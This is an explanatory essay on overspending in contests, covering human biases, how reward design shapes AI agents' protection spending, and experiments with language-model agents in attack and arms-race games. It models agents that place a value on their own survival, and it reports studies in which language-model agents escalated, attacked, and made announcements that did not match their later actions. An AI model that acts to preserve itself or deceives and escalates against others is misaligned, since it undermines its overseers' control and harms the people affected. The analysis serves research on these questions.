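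People can end up spending as if they were spiteful by copying whoever earns the most. When players share a prize V in proportion to their spending and spend X in total, a player who spends x earns x(V/X − 1). As long as X is below V, the biggest spender earns the most. If everyone then copies that player, total spending rises until it equals the prize, even though each player only wanted to earn more. Fallucchi and colleagues found signs of such copying in the groups that shared the prize and saw everyone's results. This would explain why more information increased spending in those groups, although it reduced spending in the contests with one winner.

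### Fear of loss and overconfidence

Some biases, such as loss aversion, should reduce spending in a two-player contest. If players give losses λ times the weight of gains, each spends V/(3 + λ) in equilibrium on a prize worth V. A player who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would spend 20 on a prize of 100 instead of 25. In the 2016 experiment, nearly all the students were loss-averse by Sheremeta's measure, and the more loss-averse students bid somewhat less. But even the most loss-averse bid more than $3 on average, so some other cause must have more than offset the effect of loss aversion.

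Risk aversion usually reduces spending in fixed-prize experiments as well, but it can increase spending in the production games of the previous section. In a fixed-prize contest, unspent money is safe, so a cautious player spends less. In the production games, unspent money goes into the pie, where the player may still lose it, so a cautious player may spend more on protection.

People also tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate larger ones. Sheremeta reports that, under a standard estimate of this bias, equilibrium spending falls from 0.25V to 0.13V with two players but rises from about 0.06V to 0.07V with fifteen, who each have only a small chance of winning. The bias could therefore add to overspending in large groups but not between two rivals.

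Overconfidence has a similar pattern in the model of Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*. Each player believes that their own spending counts λ times as much as it really does, where λ now measures overconfidence. With n players and the ratio formula, each spends

x = λ(n − 1)V / (λ + n − 1)²

Suppose the prize is 100 and each player thinks their own spending counts double. With two players, each spends 22.2 instead of 25, because each thinks they are already likely to win and sees less need to spend. With five players, each also spends 22.2, but would have spent only 16 without overconfidence. Each expects a poor chance of winning and overestimates how much extra spending would improve it. Together, the five spend 111, more than the prize is worth.

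In general, more overconfidence increases spending if λ is below n − 1 and reduces it if λ is above n − 1. More overconfidence also draws more people into the contest. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris conclude that overconfidence can't explain overspending between two players, but this depends on what people are overconfident about. In an earlier model by Ludwig and others, a player who underestimates the cost of their effort spends more even against a single rival. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris argue that people usually know the costs and misjudge their chances, but they leave laboratory tests of their predictions to future research.

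### Impulsiveness

When Sheremeta presented his research at universities, he asked the audience how much they would bid against one rival for $100. Many academics said $50. Half the prize was also one of the most common bids among his students. That is twice the equilibrium bid, though it feels like a natural answer.

He measured the tendency to go with such answers using the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three short arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Students who got all three wrong bid $4.38 on average, and those who got all three right bid $2.56. Given how the other students bid, the first group could expect to earn 7 cents from the contest and the second 77 cents.

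Sheremeta then compared the possible causes by including all the measures in a single statistical analysis. Only the reflection test and students' guesses about their rival's bid still predicted how much students bid, while quiz scores, loss aversion, bids for the empty prize and competitive choices no longer did. He concluded that impulsiveness is the most important cause of overspending.

That conclusion may be too strong. The reflection test also requires some mathematical skill, although scores on a separate mathematics test did not predict bids once he accounted for reflection. Students with low reflection scores also made more competitive choices and did worse on the quiz, so it is hard to determine statistically which of these related traits causes the bids. Even the students with perfect reflection scores bid 28 per cent more than the equilibrium.

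There is also some evidence that the link between reflection and better decisions depends on whether money or time is at stake. Breaban, Noussair and Popescu (2018), in *Contests with money and time*, studied all-pay auctions in which people competed with either money or their own time. Average earnings were negative in both. People with higher reflection scores made better decisions when they played for money, but not when they played for time.

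An AI agent could overspend for some of the same reasons without human feelings. A reward bonus for winning, or a survival bonus that the agent can collect only by winning, would act like w. A reward for finishing ahead of a rival would act like r. An agent that chooses partly at random, or learns only from wins and losses, could also make the same mistakes as the players that Fallucchi and colleagues studied. Fear of loss and impulsiveness are human traits, but a language model trained on human writing might pick up the habit of bidding half the prize. For other learned agents, the size of w and r depends mainly on what their developers reward.

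## How an agent's reward and training change its spending

A learned agent is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Developers choose the reward, so they influence how hard the agent competes, whether they mean to or not. The production-or-protection model gives an idea of how large that influence could be. The figures for the eleven-unit game below are calculated from the model, not measured in real agents, and assume that each agent starts with 5 units and can spend fractions of a unit.

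### Team, selfish and relative rewards

We can model an agent's reward as its own payoff plus *a* times its rival's payoff. If *a* is 0, the agent is selfish. If *a* is 1, it has a full team reward, under which a unit won by the rival is worth as much as a unit of its own. If *a* is −1, it has a pure relative-payoff objective, and only the gap between the two payoffs matters.

If the agents fight, agent 1 expects R · p1 − x1 and its rival expects R · (1 − p1) − x2. Adding a times the second payoff to the first gives

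reward of agent 1 = (1 − a) · R · p1 − x1 + a · (R − x2)

Agent 1 cannot affect the last term. The rest is the basic contest for a prize of (1 − a)R, so in equilibrium each agent spends

x = (1 − a)R/4

This is the earlier formula for spiteful people, with spite written as a negative a.

| Reward | a | Each spends | Pie left | Each expects | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1 | 0 | 11 | 5.50 | 0% |
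| Partly team | 0.5 | 1.38 | 8.25 | 4.13 | 25% |
| Selfish | 0 | 2.75 | 5.50 | 2.75 | 50% |
| Partly relative | −0.5 | 4.13 | 2.75 | 1.38 | 75% |
| Purely relative | −1 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 91% |

In the last row the formula gives 5.5 units, but the agents have only 5 to spend. They reach that limit once a falls to about −0.82.

The table assumes that both agents have the same reward, which is unlikely if different firms trained them. A full team agent that meets a selfish one spends nothing on protection. In the whole-number game, the selfish agent spends 1 unit and takes the other 10. This is a good result by the team agent's own reward, since 10 of the 11 units survive, but its owner gets nothing.

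Less extreme rewards also leave the owner with less money. Against a selfish rival, a selfish agent expects 2.75 units, while an agent with a set to either 0.5 or −1 expects 2.44. The rival expects 4.89 units against the partly team agent but only 1.22 against the relative one. An owner who wants the most money and faces a selfish rival therefore does best with a selfish reward. Team rewards would save both owners a great deal, but neither has a reason to adopt one alone, so the owners face the original problem again when they choose their rewards.

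*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes giving simulated agents "genes" and rewarding each agent for the success of others in proportion to the genes they share.

In the proposal's example, type A shares 60 per cent of its genes with type B, and B shares 20 per cent with type C. If *a* equals the share of genes two agents have in common, agents of types A and B would each spend 1.1 units on protection in the eleven-unit game, while agents of types B and C would each spend 2.2.

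Some rewards don't depend on the size of the pie. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains language agents on two-player games in which a win typically earns +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In the production game, an agent with that reward would lose nothing when the pie shrinks, so it would put all 5 of its units into protection.

Rewarding an agent for its standing relative to rivals raises its spending only on things that improve that standing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rival economies, each valuing its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If AI safety work slows capability growth, both economies cut that work to the minimum.

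### A bonus for surviving

An agent may also place a value S on its own survival, beyond anything it wins. If a fight eliminates the loser, this survival bonus has the same effect as the human pleasure in winning, and each agent spends

x = (R + S)/4

With S at 5, each spends 4 units instead of 2.75, and the pie falls from 5.5 units to 3.

The bonus also changes what the agents will accept in talks. Settling saves a bonus worth S, because a fight would leave only one agent alive to receive it. In the earlier example, the pie is 8 units and agent 1 would win a fight three times in four. Without a bonus, the only division both agents accept is 6 units for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. With S at 2, agent 1 accepts 5.5 units or more, because it has a one in four chance of losing the bonus in a fight. Agent 2 accepts 0.5 or more. They can now agree on any division that gives agent 1 between 5.5 and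 7.5 units.

The agents still spend (R + S)/4 each if they share the saving equally, because each then receives what it would expect from a fight plus S/2, and that extra amount does not depend on its spending. Self-preservation makes agents both arm more heavily and settle more readily. With S at 5, a fight is worth 4 to each agent and a settlement is worth 6.5, but each ends up with only 1.5 units of the pie after subtracting its spending. Spending would stay at 2.75 despite the bonus only if the agents divided the pie strictly by their odds of winning and ignored the threat of elimination.

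If only one agent has the bonus, its rival can exploit it. With even odds, a pie of 8 and S at 2, the self-preserving agent will accept as little as 3 units to avoid a fight, while its rival will not accept less than 4. If the rival can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it keeps 5.

A survival bonus of 11 units would produce as much spending in a fight as a pure relative-payoff objective, but the two have opposite effects on bargaining. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that cooperation has no benefit in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Two purely relative agents are in that position even when a fight is destructive. If two equally strong selfish agents were competing for 8 units and a fight would destroy half of them, each agent would gain 2 units by settling. Two relative agents would have an expected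 payoff gap of zero whether they fought or settled, so they would have no reason to avoid the damage.

### Risk aversion

An agent trained to maximise its average reward is neutral towards risk in that reward. It can still be cautious about resources if each extra unit it wins adds less reward than the last. As with people, this caution can raise or lower spending, depending on whether unspent resources are at risk.

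If each agent's reward in a winner-take-all fight over the pie is the square root of what it wins, 4 units are worth only twice as much as 1. Each agent then cares more about winning something and less about the size of the pie, so equilibrium spending rises from R/4 to R/3, or 3.67 units each.

In a contest for a fixed prize of 100, two agents with the same square-root reward, each starting with 50, would spend about 21.7 each instead of 25. If the agents share the pie in proportion to their protection, there is no lottery, so each spends 2.75 units whatever its attitude to risk.

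A cautious agent is also easier to bargain with. Under the square-root reward, an even chance of winning 5 units is worth the same as 1.25 units for certain, so the agent would accept half of what a risk-neutral agent would demand. Training an agent to be cautious could therefore lead to fewer fights without reducing the resources spent preparing for them.

### Selection among a few competitors

Developers can also train several versions of an agent and keep the most successful, which can favour behaviour that the reward does not encourage. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a newcomer with a different strategy cannot do better than the rest.

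Equilibrium spending fails this test in a small group. If two agents compete for a prize worth 100 and both spend 25, each expects a payoff of 25. If one raises its spending to 35, its own payoff falls to 23.3, but its rival's falls to 16.7. Selection on relative success would therefore favour the bigger spender, even though it earns less than before. The pressure to spend more stops when both spend 50 and expect a payoff of zero. If one agent then cuts back to 40, it expects 4.4 but its rival expects 5.6, so selection would not favour the cut.

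*Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2004) derives the stable level of spending for any number of competitors. *Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) restates the result. Each of n competitors spends mV/n, where V is the prize and m is decisiveness, so their total spending is mV regardless of n. For a prize of 100 and m = 1, the two standards compare as follows.

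| Competitors | Equilibrium spending each | Stable spending each | Equilibrium total | Stable total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The gap narrows in larger groups because one competitor's extra spending does less harm to each of the others. Group size here means the number of agents competing for survival, even if they meet in pairs. When N agents play the production game in random pairs and selection compares each with the average of the rest, the effect is the same as setting a to −1/(N − 1). Stable spending is then the full 5 units with two agents, 3.06 with ten and 2.78 with a hundred.

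When m is above 1, the stable total spending exceeds the prize. For example, two competitors with m at 1.5 would each spend 75 on a prize of 100. The usual explanation is that players copy whoever does best. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objected that this is implausible when m is above 1, because copying can leave players worse off than if they had stayed out. The objection is weaker for agents in training, which cannot leave unless the developer gives them that option.

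Leininger defends the result in another way, by arguing that in nature a winner's gain comes at the losers' expense. Each of n competitors for a prize of V therefore has V to gain and V/(n − 1) to lose. If two compete for a prize of 100, each has 200 at stake, and by that measure they never spend more than the contest is worth. This helps to explain why animals fight so hard, and it resembles the effect of a survival bonus. But it changes only the value that spending is compared with, and the competitors still use up just as many resources.

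### What happened when people faced selection

Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, tested selection pressure on 336 students. Four played at a time, each with a fresh budget of 100 every round, and they shared a prize of 100 in proportion to their spending. After each round, there was a 10 per cent chance that one player would be replaced. In half of the 24 sessions the lowest earner in that round had to leave, and in the other half the computer chose who left at random. The experimenters paid players for the last round before each replacement, so those who stayed longer earned more.

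Selection reduced average spending, although theory predicts an increase, from 18.75 for players who care only about profit to 25 for players who care about survival. From the fourth replacement cycle onwards, players averaged 25.00 under selection and 27.70 without it. Individual amounts also varied much less under selection, with a standard deviation of about 11 instead of 19. Over all cycles, however, the difference in average spending was not statistically significant.

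Without selection, the students spent more than the stable level, as people in contests often do, which the theory had not predicted. Selection lowered their spending to the stable level, as the theory had predicted, but that was still a third more than the equilibrium amount.

Spending 25 protects a player in this game whatever the others do. If the other three spend y each, the player who spends 25 finishes ahead of them by

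3(25 − y)² / (25 + 3y)

The lead is never negative. It is about 4.7 against three players who spend 40 each and about 12.3 against three who spend 10 each. Selection on relative success therefore penalises extreme overspending as well as restraint.

Duffy and colleagues attribute the change mainly to who remained in the game. Newcomers behaved much the same with or without selection. Under selection, those who survived at least two replacements started an average of about 9 points from the stable level, compared with 18.5 points for those who left sooner. The survivors also moved closer to 25 over time.

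This suggests that selection could lower spending if developers start with erratic agents that overspend, but raise it if they start with agents already at equilibrium. The effect also depends on the rule for removing agents. If one of the four players had won the whole prize, the lowest earner would usually have been the biggest spender among the three losers, and a player could have survived by spending nothing. With only two players, the lower earner would usually be the loser, so removing that player would reward heavy spending.

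In the experiment, players who rated themselves one point higher on a seven-point scale of willingness to take risks spent about 1.8 more per round. This fits the calculation that caution lowers spending when unspent money is safe, although the players shared the prize and were uncertain only about what the others would do.

### Whether learning reaches the equilibrium

An agent that learns by trial and error may never settle at the predicted level of spending, though the basic contest is a favourable case. Suppose two selfish agents in the eleven-unit game take turns choosing the best reply to each other's last choice. If the first spends 1 unit, the next three choices are 2.32, 2.73 and 2.75 units. They converge this fast because the best reply is largest when the other agent spends the equilibrium amount, so near that point a small error by one agent hardly changes the other's best reply.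 *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) proves rapid convergence for any number of identical agents, and *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) extends the proof to agents whose costs rise faster as they spend more.

Agents that differ from one another can cycle through spending levels instead of settling on one, as the work on lottery contests also found. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) shows that the cycling disappears if agents move gradually towards their best reply instead of jumping to it. Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in small steps, so it may avoid the cycling too, but a real agent has to estimate its best reply from noisy results.

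Highly decisive contests are harder to learn. If the higher spender always wins a prize of 100, an agent can beat 20 by spending 21, and its rival can then spend 22. When spending approaches 100, an agent does better by spending nothing. Its rival can then cut back, and spending starts to rise again. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) found such a cycle in an all-pay auction with a restricted set of bidding strategies and compared it to rock–paper–scissors. *Agentic Markets* (2025) explains that when a game's only equilibria require players to randomise, certain common learning methods cannot settle on them. How much a trained agent spends could then depend on when its developers stopped training it.

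This is not true of every decisive contest. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024) studied all-pay auctions in which each bidder privately knows what the prize is worth to it. In these auctions, learners converge to the equilibrium if they do at least as well over time as their best fixed strategy. Private values help because each bidder can have one best bid for each value, so nobody needs to randomise. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) summarises the wider evidence: learning can cycle or become chaotic in games generally, but experiments suggest that it often finds the equilibrium in auctions and contests.

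Exploration, the random choices an agent makes to discover what works, shifts average spending in the same way as people's careless choices. If an agent in the whole-number game spends 3 units four times in five and otherwise picks a number from 0 to 5 at random, it averages 2.9. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) found that exploration by one of two agents could also stop their choices from cycling in rock–paper–scissors, though in another game exploration by several agents was not enough to bring them to a single outcome.

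Agents trained in the same way can still behave differently. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two agents with symmetric starting positions learned to avoid collisions, but one did more of the giving way. The basic contest has only a symmetric equilibrium, so such a difference is more likely where a clash would be very damaging and one side gains by yielding.

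### Experiments in which agents produce, guard or take

Reinforcement-learning researchers have built many worlds in which agents can gather resources or interfere with each other. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), agents collected apples from a shared stock and could temporarily disable one another by tagging. A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably. Agents in groups first fought when apples were scarce, then learned to tag each other even when apples were more plentiful. The fighting helped preserve the stock, because disabled agents could not harvest.

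*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) let up to four agents choose between farming their own land and invading a neighbour's. Agents earned one point per turn for each square they held. In one worked example, an invader with eight squares gained a 25-point bonus on top of its 8 points from farming, while its victim lost 10. Only the prospect of retaliation could deter an invasion, since the game had no separate option to buy protection.

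Two other early studies concern agents that defend too little. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), four agents gathered two kinds of food and learned to trade in pairs. One agent sometimes disrupted a trade until the others gave up some food, which lost them less than defending it would have. A test in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) places an aggressor among eight agents that hold territory. Its designers expect a group that can still defend itself to do much better than one that divides the land just as fairly but can no longer fight. Training that removes all conflict may therefore leave agents exposed to outsiders with a different reward.

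Newer experiments have larger worlds. In one of them, reported in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents achieved less and stayed near one another less often when they could attack each other. Agents had difficulty learning from a shared reward, probably because they could not easily tell which of their own actions had raised the group's score. The model's prediction of zero spending under a full team reward therefore assumes that agents can learn which actions raise that reward.

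*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment to the production-or-protection game. The agents lived on a grid of 900 cells and could move, carry seeds and water, harvest plants, or protect the cells around them. Each agent's reward came only from the plants it ate, minus small penalties for its actions. The most nourishing plant needed cultivation, and any agent could eat what another had grown.

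During a million training episodes, small groups of agents learned to farm if wild food was scarce and the agents gave enough weight to future rewards. With more than about five agents, farming failed because too many of them ate the crops without helping to grow them. Keeping agents in the same positions from one episode to the next raised the limit on group size to about ten.

Hamon and colleagues then let agents with high total rewards copy themselves, and removed those with low totals. Farming survived as the population grew to 32, the simulation's maximum. An agent reproduced when its own reward passed a fixed threshold, so harming a neighbour helped it only if it also gained food. Selection on absolute success removes the advantage that makes spite stable in a small contest, so this finding does not contradict the result that selection favours spite.

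None of these experiments compares protection spending with an equilibrium level. Hamon and colleagues record how often agents use the protective action but do not calculate a benchmark for it. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents divide their capacity between production, militarisation and improving the environment, but the baseline is a set of rule-based agents. The comparison is feasible in simple games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a test in which pairs of simulated firms chose how much to produce and the equilibrium was 3 units each. All three learning methods settled near that figure, and one averaged 2.89. Training agents on the eleven-unit game with different values of *a* would show whether their spending also follows the formula.

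### From zero-sum training to shared gains

Agents often learn games such as Go through self-play, in which they train against copies of themselves. The opponent is always equally strong, but self-play may limit the kinds of behaviour an agent learns to expect. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in the short run by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. Agents that trained only against one other learner ended up betraying each other, while those that also played against a varied set of fixed strategies learned to cooperate.

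By playing varied opponents, the agents learned to identify each one and adapt to it within a single match. An adaptable agent is open to extortion, because a rival can act so that conceding is the agent's most profitable response. When two agents tried to extort each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Training against varied opponents might affect protection spending in a similar way, but the prisoner's dilemma offers only two choices and has no shared resource that shrinks as the players arm.

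Habits learned in zero-sum games could do harm in games where both sides can gain. An agent that has learned to treat every loss to its rival as a gain would behave as if a were −1, and in the eleven-unit game it would spend all 5 units even if its new reward counted only its own payoff. Further training under the new reward should correct this, but an agent deployed without it might keep the habit.

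There is some evidence that zero-sum training affects behaviour elsewhere. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on two-player zero-sum games and found that the reasoning skills they gained carried over to other tasks, but a model could reason better without becoming more competitive. An agent's beliefs about the game may also matter. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that language-model agents tended to cooperate over several rounds when told in the prompt that the game was not zero-sum.

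## What language-model agents do in conflict games

A language-model agent chooses its actions by generating text. A program describes the situation to a model such as GPT-5 in a prompt, picks out the action from the model's reply and includes the result in the next prompt. Researchers have had such agents play many economic games, but few let an agent choose how much to spend on protection. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of language models with people in strategic games. None used a Tullock contest (the basic contest under the ratio formula) or an all-pay auction.

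### People against trained bidders

The closest study since then, Ferraz and Houf (2026), *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, used a different kind of agent. It had 1,395 people play a live all-pay auction for 100 points. Two players raised a standing bid in steps of 5. Both paid their last bid whether they won or lost, and only the player who was behind could stop. Suppose a player has bid 95 and the rival 100. The player loses 95 points by giving up but only a net 5 by winning at 105, so both players have a reason to bid past the value of the prize.

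Each pair played 30 rounds. Some people faced another person, and others faced a neural network trained on about 104,000 actions by 206 human pairs. One version of the network imitated typical play, and the other gave more weight to choices that had turned out well. Ferraz and Houf also varied what they told people about the opponent, without telling them anything false, so that they could separate the effect of the opponent from the effect of the description.

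The median pair's average closing price was 50 points, at which the winner gains 50 and the loser pays up to 45. About 14 per cent of pairs averaged more than 100, where even the winner loses points. Facing either kind of agent lowered the median price by about 9 points. Even so, both players finished with positive earnings in only 5.1 per cent of the pairs that included an agent, compared with 14.9 per cent of human pairs. Two people sometimes took turns winning at low prices. Both players finished ahead in only 28 of the 206 pairs in the training data, which was too few for the agents to learn how.

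How the opponent was described mattered about as much as what the opponent actually was. The median price rose by 6.7 points when people read that they were or might be facing a human, and fell by 8.8 points when they read that they might be facing an AI trained to play optimally. Calling the opponent simply "an AI" had no detectable effect. The descriptions mainly changed how often people raised their own bid while already ahead, a move that gains nothing unless it discourages the rival.

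These agents were not language models, and the repeated auction has no clear equilibrium price to compare with the 50 points. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of language models with people in either kind of contest yet.

### Bids under the ratio formula

In one study, Yao and colleagues had language models play a game with the payoffs of the basic contest, but they presented it as bidding for network capacity and included no human players. Each agent paid its bid and received a share of the capacity equal to its share of all the bids. The capacity was worth 2 to each of the two agents, so the equilibrium bid was a quarter of that, or 0.5.

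Agents built on Google's Gemini moved to the equilibrium when prompted to maximise their profit in the current round only. A different prompt gave them ten rounds and explained that if both cut their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares and save money. It also suggested bidding low, matching a rival's low bids and punishing high ones. Bids then fell well below equilibrium, quickly reaching 0.1 and 0.2 in one run.

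If both agents bid 0.1, they waste 10 per cent of the prize instead of 50. Each could raise its profit for one round from 0.90 to about 1.21 by bidding 0.35, so bidding 0.1 is restraint rather than a best reply. But the prompt supplied the strategy, so the result shows only that these agents could follow it. The agents also shared the capacity, so neither risked losing everything.

Yao and colleagues found that agents in larger groups cooperated when they could see each individual bid but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. An agent can work out its own payoff from the total, so agents that cared only about profit should have played the same way in both cases.

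### Attack or wait

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on conflict between language models, covering 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Gemini. In each period, every agent chose either to attack or to do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst as attacking a passive rival, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked, but gave them no numerical values. Games lasted at most ten periods, but agents learned this only in the condition with a known end.

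Chupilkin ran each condition 20 times with each model. The table shows how many games ended in an attack and what share of all agents attacked. The figures for individual models and the last column follow from the totals and differences in the paper.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All games | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% | 49% |
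| Three agents | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% | 62% |
| Two agents, known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Two agents with messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% | 26% |

The choice of model mattered as much as the rules. In the basic game, GPT-5 almost always ended up in conflict and Sonnet never did. An average across the four models is therefore a poor predictor of how any particular agent would behave.

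Adding a third agent makes conflict more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because there is one more agent that might attack. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49 to 62 per cent. In 33 of the 65 three-agent games that ended in attack, all three attacked at once.

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 conflicts began in the first period, as did 33 of the 34 in the game with messages. Most of those 34 were attacks by one agent on a passive rival. Chupilkin concludes that messages helped agents to reassure each other and build trust. But by his description, agents could read each other's messages only from the following period, so most of the drop in conflict happened before anyone had received one. Knowing that they could communicate, or reading about it in the prompt, seems to have made agents more peaceful at the start. The messages themselves may have helped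 to keep the peace afterwards, but peace also lasted without them in all but one of the basic games that had no attack in the first period.

### Known endings

When agents knew the game would last ten periods, all 80 games ended in attack, 60 of them in the first period. Chupilkin explains this by backward induction. An agent has nothing to lose by attacking in the last period, so its rival should attack in the ninth, and so on back to the start. Gemini's written reasoning followed these steps to the conclusion that attacking at once was the only sound strategy.

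That conclusion does not follow from the prompt. An attack ends the game, so an agent that attacks early gives up any payoff from later periods. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and the points add up over time. If both agents keep the peace until the last period and then attack, each collects 29 points. An agent that attacks a passive rival in the first period gets 4. Even in the ninth period, waiting brings 5 points, 3 now and 2 in the last period, while attacking brings 4. Other numbers could make an early attack worthwhile, but the prompt gave none. The models may have applied a textbook argument about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal does not end the game, without checking whether it fitted these rules.

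Known endings have had different effects in other studies. Yao and colleagues ran a ten-round game in which two firms chose how much to produce. The agents cooperated by producing 3.75 units each, but one raised its output to 4.5 units in the ninth round and in the tenth produced the amount that maximised its own profit given the other's output. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters from Qwen 2.5, an older open family, and found no last-round betrayal.

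The Qwen models played a repeated game in which four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so a player gains by keeping a token even though the group gains more if it is contributed. People typically start by contributing about half and then cut back. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, even when the prompt pointed out the final round, but were higher when the number of rounds was indefinite than when it was fixed. Teo infers that the models responded to the type of game and did not work through its rounds. He also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which other models abruptly stopped cooperating in the last round.

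### What the agents gave as reasons

Each agent in Chupilkin's experiment wrote down its reasoning along with its choice. GPT-5 often argued that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst outcome. Sonnet more often wrote that peace was worth testing because it might continue for many periods. Chupilkin sorted the explanations by recurring phrases. In the basic game, about 51 per cent gave the possible length of the game as a reason to cooperate and 28 per cent argued for striking first as a precaution. With three agents, the first share fell to 41 per cent and the second rose to 34 per cent. Backward induction accounted for 27 per cent of explanations when the end of the game was known and about 1 per cent in the basic game.

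These shares give peaceful agents far too much weight. A peaceful game produced twenty explanations, ten from each agent, while a game that ended in the first period produced two. By this count, about five in six explanations in the basic game came from the 35 per cent of games that stayed peaceful. An explanation is also only generated text and may not give the real cause of the agent's choice.

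The attack rates also cannot be used as a measure of protection spending. Agents had no budget, no way to defend themselves and nothing to produce. In any single period, attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so an agent that attacks may be following its incentives. Because agents had only two options, the game also cannot measure how much an agent would overspend.

### Agents that can build up forces

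In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, twenty GPT-5-mini agents could build productive capacity or military force for up to 40 turns. An agent that attacked with more force than its neighbour always won. Both sides lost as many units of force as the defender had, and the attacker could take one unit of productive capacity for each unit of force it had left. With 8 units against 5, for example, the attacker kept 3 and took up to 3 units of capacity. A defender that matched the attacker's force lost nothing, so agents had a strong reason to arm. Production and excess military force also used up a shared environment, and everyone lost if it ran out.

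Letting agents see their neighbours' holdings almost tripled the number of attacks. In a later set of runs, agents could also announce whom they meant to attack next. The share of runs in which the environment ran out fell from 40 to 7 per cent, but attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and the share of agents surviving fell from 65 to 35 per cent. This differs from Chupilkin's result, where the chance to send messages came with fewer attacks. Here, agents could announce only future attacks, and an attack did not end the game, so communication served a different purpose.

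About 44 per cent of announcements did not match what the agent did next when the prompt had not given it permission to lie. The share rose to 65 per cent when the prompt gave permission. Most mismatches were empty threats or attacks on a different target, and at most about 2 per cent of announcements promised peace before an attack. Some mismatches may not have been lies, since an agent could have changed its plan when it saw the new state of the game. The experiment had no equilibrium benchmark, so it cannot show whether agents armed too much.

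In an earlier experiment, Rivera and colleagues reported in 2024 that eight simulated nations, run by five off-the-shelf language models, soon began arms races even from a neutral start. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), all five models escalated even when peaceful options were available. Those models predate GPT-5, so the result is better evidence of how language models behaved in 2024 than of how they behave now. The experiment also has no equilibrium to compare the models' behaviour with, and a country that arms because its neighbours are arming may be making its best reply, as the parties do in the production-or-protection model.

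### How much the wording matters

Chupilkin tested one wording for each condition. He argues that asking for the same result under every possible prompt makes no sense, because there is no defined set of prompts to sample and a small change in wording can change the game. That is reasonable, but a researcher can still write ten descriptions with identical rules and payoffs and check whether the attack rate stays the same. Without that check, the 65 per cent attack rate may be partly due to the word "attack" or to a ranking that puts attacking a passive rival first.

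In experiments by Yao and colleagues, the same type of agent reached the equilibrium under one prompt and bid far below it under another. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, the agents' play became unstable and depended heavily on the model. Some of the prompt changes altered the real incentives, since a longer game gives agents a reason to cooperate. But advising agents to bid low changed only what they had been told about strategy.

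The setting of a game may matter too. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* cites findings that language models often respond more aggressively than people in military simulations. When the task is to divide money, they tend to appear fairer than people. The two groups of studies differ in much more than setting, so the contrast is only weak evidence that setting matters. A direct test would describe the same contest to some agents as a war, to others as a lawsuit and to others as a raffle, with the same numbers each time.

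### Fairer than people, or closer to equilibrium

Most of the evidence outside conflict games suggests that language models lack the human tendency to overspend. The bargaining studies that Teo reviewed generally found that models made more equal offers than people and rejected fewer unfair ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026) describes some models that kept as much as they could, others that divided money much as people do, and an "altruistic" pattern in which a model gave away well over half.

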